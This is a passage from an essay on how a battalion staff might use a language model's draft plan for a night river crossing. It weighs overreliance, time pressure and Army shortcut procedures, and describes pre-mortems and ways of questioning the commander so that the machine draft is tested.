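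In other experiments that Zhang and Reicherts review, people relied on recommendations sensibly for easy decisions but much too heavily for hard ones. Overreliance also grew with repeated use, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. In a headquarters, the lieutenant colonel will most want the model's help with hard problems, where she is least able to check its answers, and a staff that has adopted twenty decent drafts in exercises may look less closely at the next.

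The military evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The Army War College team at first missed the resource limits in Donovan's draft. Its members knew how to check resources, just as pilots know about traffic at a diversion airport, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake. But no second team planned the same mission without Donovan, and people overlook resource limits in their own plans too, so working from Donovan's draft may not have caused the mistake.

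Unlike a single pilot, a staff can protect itself by having its members look at the problem separately. A captain in the diversion study said that he tries not to tell his first officer which airport he favours, because the first officer will probably just agree. He would rather hear an independent answer that might expose his own mistake. The operations officer could similarly withhold the model's draft until the commander has told him what she would do. The separate group in Thunholm's method is a similar precaution.

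She wouldn't need a finished plan, and a few pen strokes on the map at quarter past six might be enough. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that help works best while a person has a rough idea and is still working out its strengths and weaknesses. Once she has settled on a scheme, she may find it hard to accept a suggestion that doesn't fit, as the chess players did. If she has sketched the bridge rush and the model proposes the ford, she has to work out why they differ, which makes her look again at the river, the road and the enemy. If both choose the ford, she at least knows her own reasons for going upstream, which will help her when a soldier reports that the water is up to his chest.

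## When time is short, is one machine draft enough?

The operations officer's one remaining defence is that the battalion is in a hurry. He can argue this without claiming that the commander would recognise a good plan or that the model is an expert. The ford plan may not be the best available, but it looks workable, and a workable plan at half past six may be more useful than a better one at ten.

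This is satisficing, and in war it is often right. Wallin warns against orders that come "too late and too long". Schmitt and Klein think that a good plan carried out well beats a better one carried out badly, so time saved in choosing can be used to prepare. In an extreme case from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a unit is caught in a minefield under effective fire, and its commander may decide to force a way through immediately because withdrawing or clearing the mines would be riskier.

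The river crossing is less urgent than that, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. As before, p is the chance that the draft is sound and s is the chance that testing catches an unsound one. Let L be what the battalion saves by catching an unsound plan in time to replace it, and let D be the cost of the delay. Leaving aside sound plans that the staff rejects by mistake, testing is worthwhile if

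(1 − p) × s × L > D

With the earlier invented figures of p = 0.80 and s = 0.70, the left side is 0.14L, so the staff should test the draft unless the delay would do more than about a seventh as much harm as an unsound plan. In the minefield, delay may do as much harm as a bad plan, so the commander should go. At the river, the battalion could lose a company to an unsound plan, while an hour's delay would take an hour from its preparation. With a better model, whose drafts were sound 94 times in 100, a delay about a twenty-fourth as harmful as an unsound plan would be enough to justify skipping the test.

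### How the Army shortens its planning

Army doctrine doesn't forbid planning around a single COA. Commanders who are short of time may abbreviate the MDMP and, as Warrior Rising puts it, "produce a satisfactory plan". A commander can also direct a COA, which means she names one scheme and the staff develops only that one. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (McDonald and Sprang, 2022) calls this a common way to save time. So the colleague's objection that the staff had looked at only one COA isn't enough by itself.

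McDonald and Sprang, who were coaching units at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, warn that a directed course of action (COA) works well only if the enemy does what the plan assumes, and that a detailed plan built from one friendly COA and one enemy COA often lacks flexibility. They recommend laying several enemy COAs over one another on the map and looking for weaknesses in the friendly plan. They admit that this takes time and that staffs often skip it.

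For changes during a battle, the Army has a faster procedure, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP). The Lightning Press explains that leaders using it draw on their experience and intuition to understand the situation, and don't spend time writing criteria and comparing COAs. If the company's scouts report at two in the morning that the ford is chest-deep, the five steps might go like this:

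1. Compare the situation with the order. The plan assumed that the water would be knee-deep.
2. Determine what decision is needed. The main attack can't go ahead as written, so the commander has to step in.
3. Develop a COA. She considers a crossing farther upstream.
4. Refine and validate it. The staff checks whether the company can still arrive before dawn and what the defenders might do.
5. Implement it. She gives the order by radio and the staff confirms it in writing.

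The third step is very close to Klein's model. According to the U.S. Army guide, a commander without time for the MDMP settles on a "focused COA", often by wargaming in her head until she finds an acceptable one. The staff then validates it, normally by joining her in another mental wargame, and modifies or replaces it if it won't solve the problem. Even in this very quick procedure, people are supposed to test the COA before they carry it out.

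The RDSP also doesn't apply at half past six, because the battalion has only just received its mission and hasn't yet written an order for the crossing. According to the U.S. Army paper of January 2026 on division planning, the RDSP is a technique "based on an existing order" and doesn't replace the MDMP. The RDSP will be useful later in the night if people in the headquarters understand the order well enough to know what they can safely change.

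Small units can also save time by doing much of their thinking in advance. *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment*, a paper hosted by DVIDS, the US military's media service, recommends simple plays that a company has rehearsed beforehand. If the commander announces an advance with two platoons in front and one behind, the platoon leaders already have the outline of a plan and know which three rehearsals to run.

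These shortcuts rely on different people's judgement:

| Shortcut | Who supplies the scheme? | Who tests it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directed COA | The commander | The staff |
| Focused COA in the RDSP | Usually the commander | The commander, then the staff |
| Rehearsed play | The unit, in earlier training | The unit, in rehearsals |
| RPM | Usually the commander | The staff, with the commander |
| Machine draft adopted as written | The model | Nobody on the staff |

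The operations officer can fairly point out that doctrine lets people other than the commander suggest a scheme. In the RDSP, the heads of staff sections may recommend one, wherever they got the idea. But the staff would still have to do the validation he wants to skip.

### How much time does the machine save?

The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article about avoidable mistakes in the MDMP, cites a guideline that a staff should spend 30 percent of its time on mission analysis and 20 percent on developing COAs. That gives the battalion 72 minutes of its four hours for mission analysis and 48 for COA development. A model that wrote all the COAs instantly would save at most 48 minutes.

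If the staff starts writing orders at half past six and takes an hour, it finishes two and a half hours before the ten o'clock deadline. The model's drafting accounts for less than a third of that margin. The rest comes from skipping mission analysis, wargaming and comparison, and the staff could save that time whoever wrote the plan.

The language model may find a scheme no faster than the RPM. A lieutenant colonel who thinks of the ford when she sees the map can also have a tentative COA by half past six. The machine draft has a clearer advantage if she has no idea what to do or nobody can reach her.

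The next table shows what testing might add. The times are invented, but they allow the hour needed to measure the ford.

| Time | Draft adopted untested | Draft tested first |
|---|---|---|
| 6:30 pm | Staff starts writing orders | Scouts drive to the ford; staff questions the commander about the draft |
| 6:50 pm | | Staff imagines that the plan has failed and looks for reasons |
| 7:10 pm | | Staff wargames the plan against three enemy actions |
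| 7:30 pm | Orders go out | Scouts report the depth |
| 7:55 pm | | Staff starts writing orders |
| 8:55 pm | | Orders go out |

Testing takes 85 minutes, and the orders still go out 65 minutes before the deadline. Measuring the ford takes an hour but adds little delay, because the scouts do it while the staff works on something else. If the water is too deep, the commander finds out with two and a half hours left to plan. Without the measurement, she would find out only when the company arrived at three in the morning, three hours before dawn, with much of her battalion in the wrong place.

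The companies can start preparing during the tests. As Warrior Rising explains, a commander can send warning orders before the plan is complete, telling units to start moving or collecting information. At half past six, the lieutenant colonel could tell one company to prepare for a night march and a river crossing, and most of that preparation would still be useful if the ford changed.

These times assume that people can test the draft quickly. A recommendation saved more time for the pilots who had prepared before an emergency than for those who had to check it from scratch, and a staff that skipped mission analysis would also have to check the draft from scratch. If the commander needs 40 minutes to understand the draft before testing can begin, the orders go out at 9:35.

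A model could also speed up the last hour's work. If it turned the approved scheme into a draft order in a few minutes and the staff spent twenty minutes correcting it, the battalion would save more than half an hour. The time saved would be the same whether the model or the commander had thought of the ford.

### Would three drafts be better?

The operations officer could answer his colleague's objection by asking the model for two more plans, which would take perhaps two minutes. The staff would then have the usual three courses of action. But if nobody tests them, the commander will be choosing by how they look on paper. If 80 percent of drafts are sound and she can't tell which, her choice will still be sound 80 percent of the time.

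If the staff does test its plans, it has little reason to begin with three. It can test one, and ask for another only if the first fails. Using the same figures, and leaving out false alarms, a draft fails the test with probability

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

so if the drafts' faults are unrelated, the staff tests on average

1 / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 1.16 drafts

before accepting one. Testing all three would take well over twice as much work. This is Klein's serial evaluation, and a model makes it cheaper because a replacement draft takes only a minute.

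The faults may well be related, because three drafts can use different crossings and still share a misreading of the situation. The bridge rush, the ford plan and the boat crossing might all depend on the defenders staying where the afternoon's intelligence summary placed them. If the enemy has moved a platoon back to counter-attack whoever gets across, all three plans fail for the same reason. Asking the model for different COAs may not help, since it can change the route and keep the same assumption about the defenders.

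The drafts share the same training as well as the same prompt and its mistakes, so a model that tends to fill a gap in a particular way may do so each time. If the summary doesn't mention the enemy's reserves, for example, the model might write all three drafts as if there were none. A second company's model would have different training, though probably on much of the same text, and it would still receive the same summary.

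Agreement between drafts is therefore weak evidence, like the three reports from one drone flight. Disagreement can be more useful. If one draft has the company march at ten and another at midnight, the staff should find out which assumptions about the track each draft is based on. After rejecting a draft, the staff should include the reason in the next prompt, or the model may repeat the mistake at another ford.

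The staff might make better use of the model's speed by asking it for enemy plans. They could give it the ford plan, ask for six ways the defenders might defeat it, and wargame the three most worrying. This is close to what McDonald and Sprang recommend, and it fits the RPM, in which a staff plays one COA against several enemy COAs. Mistakes also matter less here, since wasting ten minutes on a silly enemy plan is less serious than losing the company to a silly plan for the battalion. But the staff may wrongly take the list as complete, when current models are weak at anticipating things that no document mentions.

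None of this proves that a staff should write three courses of action of its own. The machine draft's problem is that nobody in the headquarters has tested it, and three human plans can be untested too. They may also share a misreading of the situation, because they all depend on one intelligence officer's estimate, and two of them may have been written only to bring the total to three.

The MDMP is supposed to prevent this through COA analysis, the wargaming step. But divisions often skip that step even without a language model. The U.S. Army paper on division planning reports that they omit it in most of the large exercises its observers watch. The plan then goes from a concept to published orders without the detail that units need to coordinate with one another.

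Wargaming doesn't guarantee a real test either. McDonald and Sprang report that staffs usually play the enemy in a way that supports the plan they have chosen and avoid situations that would make it fail. They want staffs to push the plan until it fails, to learn which conditions and timings it depends on. For the ford plan, a staff could delay the company by half an hour, then an hour, until it would still be in the water at daylight. A staff that does this with one COA probably learns more about its risks than a staff that wargames three without trying to make them fail. With two days to plan, a staff could both test a COA this hard and seriously compare several, which might produce a better plan.

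### What the RPM's designers wanted software to do

Schmitt and Klein expected software to help after the commander had conceived the course of action. They thought turning it into tasks was largely mechanical work, which includes sequencing events, assigning vehicles and guns to units, and writing supporting plans for supplies and intelligence. They also hoped software could record the plan in the proper document format while people were still thinking it through, so that writing the order would cause little delay.

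A language model can do much more of this than the programs of 1999. It could turn the commander's sketch of the ford plan into a timetable, flag that two companies need the same trucks at eleven, and draft an annex for the artillery. These jobs fit the theory because the commander still reads the situation and devises the scheme. They also suit a language model because people can check much of its work against maps, vehicle lists and the clock.

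The officers in the Fort Leavenworth trial of the Recognition Planning Model wanted similar help. They mostly asked for tools to help them picture the battlefield, such as an automated map overlay showing where terrain and obstacles would block movement. They also needed a quick way to share the commander's scheme. Their electronic tools were slow and frustrating, and a hand-drawn sketch was enough to begin with. They never mentioned needing a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action.

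This is only modest evidence against machine drafts. The trial took place in 2003, and people seldom ask for a tool they can't imagine. The officers had also just learned a method in which the commander supplies the COA, so they had little reason to want software that generated one. But their requests fit the fire research, in which commanders who deliberated were more often working out what was happening than choosing what to do. A model that found yesterday's rainfall and marked the flooded tracks on a map might help the lieutenant colonel more than one that wrote her a plan.

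### Questioning the commander

The Fort Leavenworth staff also tried two exercises that a headquarters could use on a machine draft. One was the commander's interview, in which the commander states her preferred COA, what she wants it to achieve and why she chose it. Staff officers and subordinate commanders then question her thinking. In the trial this often happened unplanned, but some participants thought a deliberate interview would help if a commander didn't naturally explain herself.

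The staff need to understand the plan themselves, because the model won't be leading the battalion at three in the morning. They might be tempted to ask the model why its draft uses the ford. It would readily produce a fluent explanation, which might contain useful facts but wouldn't show that anyone in the headquarters understands the plan.

The staff should question the lieutenant colonel instead, as if the plan were hers. Why send the company upstream when there are boats downstream? How long can the force at the bridge keep the defenders busy? What should the company do if it loses radio contact? If her only answer is that it was in the draft, the staff has found a part of the plan that nobody has thought through. She can then work out an answer, change the plan or drop it, and by the end she should have her own reasons for what she decides.

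### Imagining that the plan has failed

The other exercise was the pre-mortem. Its designers meant it as a check on the commander's intuition and made it optional, but the staff insisted on doing one every time it planned and kept moving it earlier. At the river it could take twenty minutes:

1. Someone reads out the plan, so that everyone is judging the same thing.
2. The leader announces that it is seven in the morning and the attack has failed badly.
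3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure.
4. They take turns reading out one reason each until they run out.
5. The staff picks the most serious reasons and decides whether to check a fact, change the plan or abandon it.

The third step matters because people write before they hear what their seniors think. Assuming failure also makes the plan easier to criticize. An officer who asks whether it might fail can sound disloyal, but in a pre-mortem everyone has to explain why the plan failed.

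A machine draft may be easier to criticise in this way than a colonel's favourite idea, since nobody's pride depends on it. The supply officer might write that the trucks got stuck, and the intelligence officer that the enemy heard them. Someone who has spoken to the neighbouring battalion might remember that it is using the same track at two o'clock. The model can add its own list, but it should do so only after people have finished theirs, because otherwise they may just elaborate on its ideas.

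A pre-mortem can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. If everyone believes the map, they may all forget to ask about the depth. The Fort Leavenworth participants found pre-mortems useful, but the trial didn't measure how many fatal flaws the pre-mortems caught, and the staff was examining its own commander's plans.

### Signs that someone has tested the draft

Klein's model suggests better ways to tell whether the lieutenant colonel has tested the ford plan than looking for her signature. If she has simulated the plan mentally, she should be able to answer three questions without looking at the draft.

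If the plan is working, she might expect the company to leave at midnight, be halfway to the ford by half past one and find the water at knee height, with the defenders still watching the bridge. The most likely failure may be that the track is muddy and the company arrives after four. If scouts find before midnight that the water is above the waist, she will abandon the plan, keep the company back and rush the bridge.

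The last answer must include a time as well as an event, because a warning is useless once the company can no longer turn back. McDonald and Sprang want staffs to use wargames in much the same way, to work out which conditions would make the plan fail, what signs would reveal them and when the commander needs to know.

These three questions are inferred from Klein's model, and nobody has shown that commanders who answer them well catch more bad plans. Researchers could test this by adding the questions to an experiment that includes deliberately flawed drafts and checking whether officers who give specific answers reject more of them.

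The signs could also mislead, because a model can write plausible answers to all three and a commander could memorise them. Memorised answers would help her less with a follow-up question that changes a fact, such as "If a fallen tree blocks the track four kilometres out, do you still expect the company to make it?" She can probably work out an answer if she has imagined the march, but may have to go back to the screen if she has only memorised a list.

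Skilled people can't always explain what they know. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the hot, quiet house would have done badly if someone had demanded his reasons first. This is a good reason not to delay an experienced commander who is acting on her own reading of a fire. The reason is weaker when she has just read a model's plan, because she may have no unspoken knowledge behind it. If she can't say what should happen next, her staff should assume that she hasn't tested the plan.
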